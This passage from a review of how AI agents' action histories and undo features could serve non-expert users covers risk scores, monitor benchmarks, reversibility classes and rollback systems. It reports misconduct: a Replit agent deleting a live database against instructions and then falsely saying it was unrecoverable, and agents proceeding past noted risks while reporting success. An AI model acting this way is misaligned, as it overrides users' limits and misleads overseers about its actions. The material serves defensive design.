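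The researchers asked five models from the GPT-4 generation to predict these ratings. A version of GPT-4 did best, predicting 122 of 209 correctly (58.4%) when given the taxonomy, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. The models often rated harmless actions as more serious than they were. For instance, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant although it was already empty.

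Those models are long out of date, but the problem with the labels remains. The first two annotators gave the same overall impact rating in 95% of cases but agreed on how reversible an action was in only 55.5%. A newer model can't do well on a question if the people who define the right answer disagree about it. The impact ratings also measure how much say people want before an action, while a history needs to show what the action did and whether the user should do something about it now.

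### Newer models miss risks that depend on the situation

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) provide more recent scores in *OSGuard*. They collected 324 actions by computer-use agents, and people labelled each one as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. An unrelated action doesn't help with the task but does no material harm. An unsafe action has a consequential side effect that the task doesn't require, such as exposing data or changing the wrong file. This distinction would be useful in a history because it separates merely odd behaviour from behaviour that could hurt the user.

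Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the models tested, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly. GPT 5.1 scored 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.2%. Newer models have since surpassed all three, so these are not the best scores possible today.

The models did much worse on 58 actions from tasks in which the danger came from the situation, and none labelled more than 57% of them correctly. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear her YouTube history, but the browser also holds entries from other sites. Deleting everything would complete the request but also destroy records she wanted, so the safe action is to delete only the YouTube entries.

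The fact that makes an action risky may also appear several screens before the action. In *SEAM* (2026), researchers asked models whether an agent should go ahead with a harmful step or stop. The models answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of cases when the record on screen showed the fact that made the step harmful. When the agent had read that fact earlier, in the email with the request, they answered "stop" in only 2% to 14% of cases.

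These tests concern decisions made before an action. Software that marks actions after the run has an advantage because it can check the whole record and what actually changed. For example, it could detect that 40 entries from other sites disappeared along with the YouTube ones. This only helps if the history stores those facts and the software uses them instead of judging each line alone.

A history could show where an agent noted a risk in its reasoning. *SEAM* describes agents that noted a potential safety issue, confirmed the action anyway, and reported success without telling the user about the issue. But a history couldn't rely on these notes, because two of the agents almost never wrote down the danger.

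### What a single risk score hides

Many product designers would be tempted to reduce all this to one number. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) presents a four-step framework for calculating one, which developers and organisations can use to decide whether an agent may go ahead with an action.

1. It chooses the dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, and the contexts that matter for each, such as what a folder contains.
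2. A language model gives each context a score from 0 (no risk) to 1. People can correct the scores.
3. Within each dimension, AURA takes a weighted average of the context scores.
4. It takes a weighted average across the dimensions and multiplies the result by 100.

In symbols, with *s* for a score, *p* for the weight of a context *c* within a dimension *d*, and *u* for the weight of a dimension:

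```
risk = 100 × Σ_d [ u_d × Σ_c ( p_cd × s_cd ) ] / Σ_d u_d
```

Sharing the receipts folder could be scored as follows, using invented numbers. The privacy score combines two contexts. The folder contains bank details (score 1.0, weight 0.75), and the agent sent the link to only one person (score 0.6, weight 0.25). The privacy score is therefore 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the action also scores 0.8 for going beyond the request and 0.2 for being hard to undo, and privacy counts double, the total is (2 × 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.7, or 70 out of 100.

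Now compare this with an agent that deletes the only copy of her photographs.

| Action | Privacy | Beyond the request | Hard to undo | Risk if privacy counts double | Risk if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the receipts folder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 70 | 63 |
| Deleted the only copy of the photographs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 |

Which action is rated worse depends on a weight that the user never sees. Satta Chiris and Mishra give sample thresholds under which scores from 30 to 60 are medium risk and higher scores are high risk. The permanent loss of her photographs would therefore be rated medium in one version of the product and high in another.

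Averaging can also hide a serious danger. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those of the field and 10% to those of the particular action. An action that scores 1 on every action-specific dimension and 0 on the rest would total 10 out of 100, which falls in the band for automatic approval. To catch such cases, they add a second measure of how concentrated the risk is. It would be 60 out of 100 here, a sign that someone should take a closer look, but a lay user would then have two numbers to interpret.

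The worked example in *AURA* shows that the risk score is hard to interpret by itself. An agent is about to submit personal data to sign up for a website, and the risk is given as 0.58, although the formula runs from 0 to 100. A user could easily read that as almost no risk. The details are clearer. They give scores of 0.80 for consent and 0.55 for reversibility, and the remedy is to ask which email address to use. Satta Chiris and Mishra don't report testing whether users understand the score, and they designed it mainly to control agents rather than to inform users.

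Numbers also mean different things on different scales. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a harm scale from 0 to 100 with descriptions, on which 50 means a mild disruption that is easy to recover from, such as closing an application by accident. Software could use a score internally to order the entries, but the user should see a description such as "Your photographs are gone and there is no other copy", because she can't tell from a 50 or a 67 what happened.

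### Can a monitor find the decisions worth checking?

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a history needs. It tests whether a monitor, a second model that reads an agent's work, can find the decisions a user should check. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples, all about software.

In the first set, the researchers removed 484 requirements from task descriptions, and the monitor had to find the program behaviours that the descriptions no longer mentioned. In the second, they changed five behaviours in each program so that its existing tests still passed, and the monitor had to find the changes.

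The third set is the most relevant, because it comes from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In each session, the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The researchers cut the record just before the objection. The monitor had to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm, and cite the evidence. Two reviewers agreed on the reference answers in 93 of the 100 sessions.

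Sun and colleagues gave eight models either the raw record or a version organised by their own method. The method uses fixed rules to group what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported, with links to the original entries. Two other models scored how well each answer matched the reference, from 0 to 1. The best average was 0.51 with the raw record and 0.52 with the organised one. The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the raw record, and in 37% to 61% with the organised one.

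The monitor was least dependable on long runs, where a user would need it most. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence in the raw record fell from about 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

All of these sessions contained a decision worth checking. The researchers therefore ran a second test with 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that did not.

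| Model | Record | Flagged, among sessions with such a decision | Flagged, among sessions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% |

With the raw record, GPT-5.6 Luna found 90% of the problem sessions, but only because it flagged nearly everything. With the organised record, GLM-5.3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the real cases. The organised record helped all three models find real cases and avoid false alarms, so it makes sense to build the history from linked records before asking a model what matters in it.

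The results may understate what monitors can do, because the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or set it low in most of the models. They may also overstate how well monitors would work for other users, because the real sessions include only decisions that a programmer noticed and objected to. A non-expert's worst problems may be the ones she never notices. The study also did not measure whether the flags helped anyone make a better decision.

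### Thirteen marks for four risks

Even a much better marker would produce mostly false alarms, because risky actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them risky, and a marker catches 90% of the risky actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it would flag 3.6 risky actions and 9.8 others, so about 73% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Risky | Not risky | Total |
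|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 3.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Not marked | 0.4 | 186.2 | 186.6 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The user sees about 13 marks, of which fewer than 4 are right. The false alarms outnumber the correct marks because 5% of the 196 harmless actions is more than 90% of the 4 risky ones. For at least half of the marks to be right, the marker could wrongly flag at most 1.8% of the harmless actions. If a run contains no risky actions, which is presumably the usual case, the user would still see about ten false alarms.

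A good benchmark score can mislead for the same reason. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, 84% of the actions that Gemini 3 Pro Preview flagged as unsafe were unsafe, but so were 40% of all the actions in the test. The reported scores imply that the model caught about 69% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flagged about 9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag about 20 actions in the run of 200, and only 3 of those flags would be correct.

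This estimate may be too pessimistic because the benchmark contains many deliberately awkward cases. The same model made no mistakes on 49 actions from ordinary runs, but that is too few to prove that false alarms are rare. A marker that wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 49 actions.

### Why people stop looking

Users respond less to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. It may explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. That result may not apply to marks in a history, which don't interrupt users as prompts do. But marks are even easier to ignore, because users can scroll past them.

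Repeated warnings can cause habituation, where users pay less attention to each one, even if every warning is correct. False warnings cause a separate problem. If most are false, and a user checks the first six of thirteen marks and finds nothing wrong, she has a sensible reason to skip the other seven. More accurate marks would help with this problem, but the only way to reduce habituation is to show fewer marks.

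Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* recommends using an action's impact and reversibility to decide how prominently to show it, partly to avoid "alert fatigue". Renaming a file gets only a log entry, while deleting a server requires permission beforehand. The article doesn't measure alert fatigue, and some of its examples are debatable. It classes sending a draft to a client as reversible and archiving an email as irreversible, although most people would say the opposite. A team that adopted the scheme would need to check what its product's "undo" really does.

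### Fewer marks, in plainer words

The easiest way to remove false alarms is to use facts the software already has. Suppose six of the 13 marks concern temporary files that the agent created and then deleted during the same run. The record shows who created them, so a simple rule can remove those marks without using a model. Seven marks remain, and about half are right. A similar rule would have prevented GPT-4's mistake with the calculator, because deleting an empty history deletes nothing.

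Grouping actions reduces the number further. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agent actions into twelve ranked classes, which range from reading data to creating other agents, with moving money in between. Twelve are too many for a home user, who could manage with four or five, such as "shared or sent", "deleted or changed", "spent" and "gave access". The ranking also needs care because it puts reading at the harmless end, even when the file contains passwords.

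Inside each group, the software should combine entries that have the same cause and need the same response. If the agent opened five folders to send five links, she needs one entry with one button to close them all. As with the treasurer's reminders, an item that differs from the rest should stay separate.

The history should order risky actions by what the user can still prevent. An open folder of receipts should rank above a deleted photograph, because somebody could copy the receipts in the next hour, while the user can restore the photograph any time this month. Certainty should matter less. A possible payment to the wrong account should rank above a definite file rename.

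A false alarm does less harm when the warning describes what the action did instead of rating its risk. If a user meant to share a folder, the label "High risk: permission change" is wrong, and after a few such errors she will stop believing it. "Anyone with the link can open Receipts 2025" is true whether or not she intended it, so a false alarm takes a few seconds of her time but gives her no reason to distrust the next entry. The warning should also include the reason the action was marked, such as "You asked to send this to one person", so that she can dismiss it without opening the details.

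The software could use her dismissals to improve the marker. If she says three times that sharing the holiday album is fine, it can stop marking that album, but it should still mark the sharing of other folders.

### Will users take an unmarked action as safe?

When a history marks risky actions, users are tempted to ignore the rest. In the run of 200 actions, this would usually be reasonable for a single entry, because the chance that an action is risky falls from 2% to about 0.2% if it is unmarked. But the unmarked actions may not all be safe. If the marker catches each risky action with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it catches all four in only 66% of such runs and misses at least one in the other 34%.

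Removing the marks wouldn't solve this. A user who faces 200 identical lines will probably read few of them, so she would miss more risky actions than the marker does. It is better to keep the marks and avoid implying checks that never took place. A green tick or the word "safe" overstates what the software has checked. So does "No risks found", unless the history lists what the software looked for. A note such as "Checked for new sharing, deleted files and payments. Did not check what the add-on sent to its maker" gives her a fair idea of what might be missing. The history should label any entry the software couldn't assess, so that it doesn't look the same as one that passed.

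The history can always list the most serious kinds of action: every payment, message to a new recipient, permanent deletion and new grant of access, whether or not the marker flags them as risky. Simple rules can find these actions without a model, as long as the software recorded them, and in most household tasks the list would be short. The marker would then set only their order and emphasis, so its mistakes could move a dangerous payment down the list but not remove it.

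This protection is weaker for actions that look ordinary. A changed formula or a wrong calendar date doesn't fall into any alarming category, and listing every edit would again give the user too many entries to read. For these actions, the user still depends on the marker, or on noticing the mistake when she compares the result with what she asked for.

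## Which actions can be undone, and how should the history offer it?

A button marked "Undo" could perform four quite different operations. The treasurer whose agent tidied the membership sheet might need all of them.

| Operation | What it does | The treasurer's example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Prevents further steps | She halts the agent after it has replaced the formulas | The deleted rows and the fixed balances |
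| Restore an earlier state | Replaces the present version with a saved one | She brings back the sheet as it was before the run | None of the agent's edits, but none of her colleagues' later edits either |
| Run an inverse action | Reverses one change and leaves the rest alone | She closes the sheet's open link | Any copies that people have already made |
| Compensate | Adds a new action that offsets an effect | She apologises to Tom Becker, who had already paid | The reminder in his mailbox |

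A user who presses "Stop" may believe that this also reverses the earlier steps, and one who restores a saved version may not expect to lose a colleague's work. The history must therefore make clear which operation it offers.

### Two sets of classes

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort agent actions into four classes. They study how much of its work an agent can undo when users change their minds while it is still working.

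- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a new file reverses its creation.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. The agent can cancel a ticket for a fee or send a correction after an email.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

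*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes meant to help decide whether an agent may act without asking.

| Class | Definition | Example | Closest class in *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The user can put the exact earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Reversible |
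| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access and passwords also belong here | Changing who can open a shared folder | None |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Sending private information to an outsider | Irreversible |

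The two schemes classify sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. Each classification suits its paper's purpose, since a correction may be enough to complete a revised task but can't make the recipient forget what she read. A history should show the user both facts: "This email can't be recalled. You can send a correction."

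They also differ on recovery that depends on somebody else. *Revisable by Design* has no class for it, so a deleted file that only the storage company can restore would have to count as compensable or irreversible. This case deserves its own label because a non-expert needs to know whom to contact.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. The last condition is easy to overlook. If the club's secretary invited everyone on the sheet to a dinner while Maria Lopez's row was missing, restoring the row would not invite her.

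The name of an action is not enough to tell whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them with the browser's own restore function. Text in a plain box came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. A history that always marked "Closed a tab" as reversible would have been wrong in several of these cases.

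People also apply the classes differently. The two researchers drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the tools that change anything, they rated 57% as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change or repair it. Annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study of phone actions also had trouble agreeing on reversibility. A label in a history is safer when it is based on a specific fact, such as "A copy from 19:03 exists", than when it is based on a general rating of the tool.

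### A graded score

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before an agent changes anything, the system searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action and scores each step, partly using weights that a person has set.

| What the system finds | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | *w*, the person's confidence in the entry |
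| An inverse that works only under a condition, such as a cancellation period | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensating action | *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what the user doesn't get back |
| An action that uses something up for good | 0 |
| An effect outside the system | 0 |

A sequence receives the score of its weakest step. Suppose an agent wants to change a seat and book a flight. The seat change has an exact inverse with *w* = 0.95. Cancelling the flight also has *w* = 0.95 but a loss of 0.3 because of the fee, so it scores 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The sequence therefore also scores 0.665, which is below POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so POLAR refuses it. The average, about 0.81, would have allowed the booking. *AURA* uses weighted averages, which can hide one serious danger among several harmless features. Taking the minimum avoids this.

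However, the minimum would be a poor summary of a finished run. The treasurer's run would probably score 0 because of the 12 emails, although she can still delete the weekly reminder and close the link. She needs to know which actions she can undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from a successor to τ-bench. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. Four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, while five of the six did worse on retail. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the test can't show whether the reversibility scores were right. The researchers describe the reverse sequence as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery will succeed.

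### The saga pattern

Database designers faced the same problem decades ago. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all. This is impractical for a task that takes hours or involves several companies. An airline, for example, can't keep its records locked while it waits for a hotel to confirm a booking. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long task into smaller transactions that take effect one at a time. Each has a compensating step, and if the task fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

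*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to agents. For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel but fail to find a car.

1. RAC sits between the agent and its tools. It writes each tool call to a permanent log before the call runs, and adds the result afterwards.
2. When the car booking fails, RAC tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job.
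3. If both attempts fail, it uses the log to work out which steps depended on which.
4. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers it saved when the agent made the bookings.
5. It tells the agent what it has cancelled, so the agent doesn't continue as if the trip still existed.

RAC gets information about which action undoes which from the tools' descriptions or from the developer. If neither provides it, RAC queries a language model. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 times better in running time and amount of text processed than methods that use a language model to plan the recovery.

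This design would need two changes to work in a user's history. First, the user must also be able to start a rollback herself. RAC starts one when a tool fails or a developer-defined check finds an error. Every tool call in the treasurer's run succeeded, so without such a check RAC would not have rolled anything back. Second, when RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, the history entry should read "No known way to undo this". RAC currently assumes that such a tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it would be dangerous in a history because the actions without a known remedy are often the ones that matter most.

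Zhai and colleagues use a related rule for users who change their instructions during a run. The agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, takes back what it can from there on, and continues. In tests with simulated tools, this wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps than starting again and produced results of similar quality. The rule suits the treasurer less well than an agent that is about to redo the rest of the task, because it compensates for later actions whether or not they were mistakes. Members who owed money could receive an apology for a correct reminder.

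### How a filesystem can keep changes reversible

Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroyed. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, interviewed for IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, recommends giving critical tasks to fixed scripts, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it. The undo file is only useful if it covers everything that changed, and agents can change files in many ways.

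*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a one-command undo. OpenDev logs every file it creates, edits or deletes through its own file tools, and the undo command reverses the latest operation. The log doesn't record files that other programs delete at the agent's request, so OpenDev also keeps a hidden version-controlled copy of the project and updates it after each step that modifies files.

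YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, moves the record into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. Every program has to go through the filesystem, so YoloFS can register a deletion whichever command caused it.

1. The agent's changes go to a separate store. The agent sees the edited files, but the user's real files stay as they were.
2. A journal records each creation, edit, deletion and renaming, together with what was there before.
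3. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't make this decision for her.

The abandoned steps stay in the journal after a return to a snapshot, so the user can still see what went wrong, and the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake.

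Restoring files doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, because reading leaves the file unchanged and the contents may already have reached the model or a stranger. YoloFS can therefore ask for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file. If the agent has already read a password, the user can change it to make the leaked copy useless, but she has no comparable remedy for a leaked medical letter.

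Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but considered them normal, such as when an installation script reset the user's settings. The real files were still intact in those three cases, but they would have stayed so only if the user noticed the problem during her review. No people took part in the test. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the agent could notice unexpected changes more easily than in a large project.

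The protection caused little inconvenience. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. But YoloFS runs on Linux from a command line and covers only files. The same idea could work for other actions if the agent saved emails as drafts and only proposed changes to sharing settings until the user had read the history. Zhai and colleagues similarly advise developers to postpone irreversible steps, because even a better model cannot take back a delivered email.

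### Rollback is rare in research on agents

*Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep memories and other records between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information and 127 that dealt with updating it.

The number of systems that could help someone like the treasurer is even smaller than 27, because that count combines systems that restore an agent's own memory, reverse a half-finished task, or deal with effects on the outside world, such as payments. The survey describes rollback of outside effects as rarer still, but doesn't count it separately. It covers research, not commercial products, so we can't tell from it how many products offer an undo button.

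*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's conversation and its working environment together, while keeping a memory of what the agent tried before. Restoring only the files could leave the agent acting as if the undone edits were still there. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) examines whether computer-use agents can restore an earlier state by themselves, which it calls a largely unexplored question. Until there is good evidence that they can, the software around the agent should keep the saved copies and provide the undo commands.

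### The Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim. Fortune (2025) says instead that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

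SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit says it fixed this by making the agent search the documentation. That should make such errors less likely, but a history shouldn't rely on the agent for this information. It should be able to check with the service that stores the checkpoints whether one exists, and show the result next to the deletion. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and started to rebuild the database by hand.

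Replit also separated the database that the agent uses for development from the one that customers use, so "rollback" now covers less. According to Replit's documentation, returning to a checkpoint restores the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database. Someone who lost live data today could not recover it by pressing "Rollback here".

The live database has its own recovery function with its own rules.

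- Only people who can edit the database may restore it.
- By default they can choose any moment in the past seven days. Some plans allow 28 days, and users can also shorten the period or switch the function off.
- A longer period stores more data, which counts towards the user's bill.
- The restored version replaces the current data, so anything that customers entered after the chosen moment disappears.
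- After restoring, the user can go further back but not forward again.

These rules are reasonable, but a user who has just lost her data needs to see them beside the restore button, not in a manual. Replit's dialog for returning to a checkpoint lists what the rollback will affect, which is a good model for other products.

### Restoring rows without losing later edits

The treasurer's sheet has the same problem as a live database, because other people keep working in it. Suppose she reads the history on Saturday, two days after the run. On Friday the secretary updated Ben Adler's phone number and typed a new balance for Jon Reed, who had paid. If the treasurer restores Thursday's version of the whole sheet, Maria Lopez's entry returns and the formulas work again, but the secretary's edits are lost.

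Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this situation with small text files. An agent edited a file, somebody else edited it later, and the researchers tried three ways to reverse the agent's edit.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
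| Merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. The tests are too small to show how often such conflicts occur, but they show that restoring an old copy can destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database, where removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began, so a check that only compared it with the starting state would have reported a perfect undo.

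The merge in these tests compares the version before the agent's edit, the version just after it, and the current version. Applied to single cells, it would treat the treasurer's sheet as follows.

| Item | Before the run | After the run | On Saturday | What the undo should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez, joined 2019 | Present | Deleted | Missing | Put the row back |
| Ben Adler's phone number | Old number | Old number | New number | Keep the new number |
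| Priya Nair's balance | Formula | $40 | $40 | Put the formula back |
| Jon Reed's balance | Formula | $40 | $0 | Ask the treasurer |

The secretary should decide what Jon Reed's balance is, because both she and the agent changed it. If she didn't also enter his payment in the payments column, the old formula would show that he still owes $40. The software can't determine which figure is right, so it should show her both.

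The undo should also leave the two real duplicates deleted. The agent removed them in the same step as Maria Lopez's row, but the treasurer probably wants only Lopez's row back, so the history has to let the treasurer choose which rows to restore.

### An undo plan for all seven actions

A saga would undo the treasurer's run from the last step to the first, so it would restore the sheet's formulas before its deleted rows. The agent deleted three of the 86 rows before it replaced the formulas, so the software saved the old formulas for a sheet of 83 rows. If the software put Maria Lopez's row back first, every row below hers would move down by one, and formulas saved by row number would land next to the wrong members.

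When the treasurer undoes the rest of the run, urgency matters more than order. She should close the link first, because anyone who has it can read 83 people's email addresses and balances. She should then remove the mail add-on's access, because it can read each new message that arrives.

She has until Monday at 9:00 to delete the weekly reminder, and removing the add-on is not a safe substitute. The agent installed the add-on on Thursday because it had no other way to send mail, and on Monday it might install another for the same reason.

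The reminder sent to Tom Becker can't be taken back, but a correction can compensate for it. The history could offer a draft such as "You have already paid. Please ignore the reminder you received on Thursday." It shouldn't send the draft automatically, because she can't take back that email either. The correction should go only to Tom, since the other reminders may have been right.

The table assumes that the treasurer owns the sheet and that the software keeps its saved copies for 30 days.

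| What the agent did | Can it be undone? | By whom? | Cost | Until when? | What else changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sheet | No. The members' details have gone to the model | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Installed a mail add-on | Future access, yes. Mail it has already read, no | The treasurer | A minute in her account settings | Any time, but it can read new mail until then | Other tasks that use the add-on stop working |
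| Deleted three rows | Yes, row by row | Anyone who can edit the sheet | None | 31 October | Rows below the restored one move down |
| Replaced the formulas | Yes, except where someone has since typed a balance | Anyone who can edit the sheet | One decision, about Jon Reed | 31 October | Balances follow new payments again |
| Sent 12 reminders | No. She can send Tom a correction | The treasurer | A second email to Tom | Any time, but preferably before he pays twice | Tom learns of the mistake |
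| Opened the sheet to anyone with the link | Access, yes. Copies that people made, no | The treasurer | None | Any time, but more people may open it until then | The link in the 12 reminders stops working |
| Scheduled a weekly reminder | Yes, completely | The treasurer | None | Before Monday at 9:00 | Members who still owe money get no automatic reminder |

### What each entry must state

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a chronological log with an "Undo" button next to every reversible action. For actions that can't be undone, it recommends telling the user so and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. This is a sound starting point, but a button alone leaves out much of what the treasurer needs to know, so each entry should show five things.

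**Whether she can undo the action.** The entry has to separate the change from its consequences. "You can close the link. This will not remove copies that people have already made" is more useful than "Reversible" or "Irreversible". The button should name the operation, for example "Close the link" or "Write to Tom". If the software can't determine whether an undo exists, the entry should show that, because she might otherwise assume there is none and give up on recoverable data.

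Some actions need the file's owner, an administrator or the service's support staff to undo them. The history entry should name the person or office to contact and give the details they will ask for, such as the time of the change and a booking number.

Undoing an action may mean paying a cancellation fee, doing an hour of work or sending an awkward email. The history should always ask the user to confirm an undo that costs money or contacts another person.

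The entry should give the exact deadline for undoing an action, such as "until Monday, 5 October, 9:00", rather than say "for a limited time". The entry also has to change once the deadline passes. On Monday afternoon, the treasurer can still cancel future reminders, but that morning's emails have gone out and need an entry of their own.

The history should show **what else the undo will change** before the treasurer confirms it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a suitable dialog for agents that operate ordinary apps. The dialog previews which steps the software would restore, marks the effects that the software can't compensate for automatically, and locks the irreversible ones, so that nobody expects a complete reversal. For the sheet, the preview would list Maria Lopez's row, the formulas and the open question about Jon Reed, and confirm that Ben Adler's new number will stay. The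 history should then record the undo as a separate action that she can reverse if she restores the wrong row.

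## Can the user believe what the history says?

The treasurer can decide what to undo only if the entries in her history are true and no important ones are missing. Both depend on where the software got its information, which can be the agent's own words, the tool calls the harness logged, or a record outside both, such as one kept by the operating system or by the service where the change took place.

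| Source | What it would hold about the 12 reminders | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's words | "I've sent the reminders." | Anything the agent left out, didn't notice or got wrong |
| The harness's log | 12 calls to the mail add-on, each with an address and a reply | What the add-on did inside each call; whether the reminders arrived |
| The operating system | The programs that ran, the files they opened and the servers they contacted | Changes inside online services; the reason for any step |
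| The mail service | 12 messages in her Sent folder, with times | Whether she or the agent sent them; everything outside her mail |

Logs from different sources are most useful in combination. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented company whose agent emails documents to outsiders. A person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log.

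For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment, with approval at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the gateway's log shows delivery, but the permission server's log shows no approval. If that log is complete, the email broke the rule despite the confirmation. Nobody can tell whether a third email broke the rule, because the company lost the server's log for that hour.

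The second email matters most for a home user. A line such as "You approved this" is weak evidence if only the agent's software recorded the approval.

### What agents leave out of their closing reports

The agent's words are the easiest source to read and the least reliable. Replit's agent, for example, told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data when he could. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined such reports using 5,851 recorded sessions of programmers working with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls and span 15 model versions.

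The researchers compared the agent's stated plan, tool-call log and final message. A small Claude model split the plans and messages into single statements, and the researchers then sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command.

On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions. In a second test, a model had to reconstruct from the final message alone which types of action the agent had taken and how often. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

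The first figure mostly shows that reports are short, which they have to be, not that they leave out what users need to know. Each statement could count for only one action, so "Sent 12 reminders" would cover one reminder and omit 11. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message had four statements, so the message could cover at most 7% of the actions.

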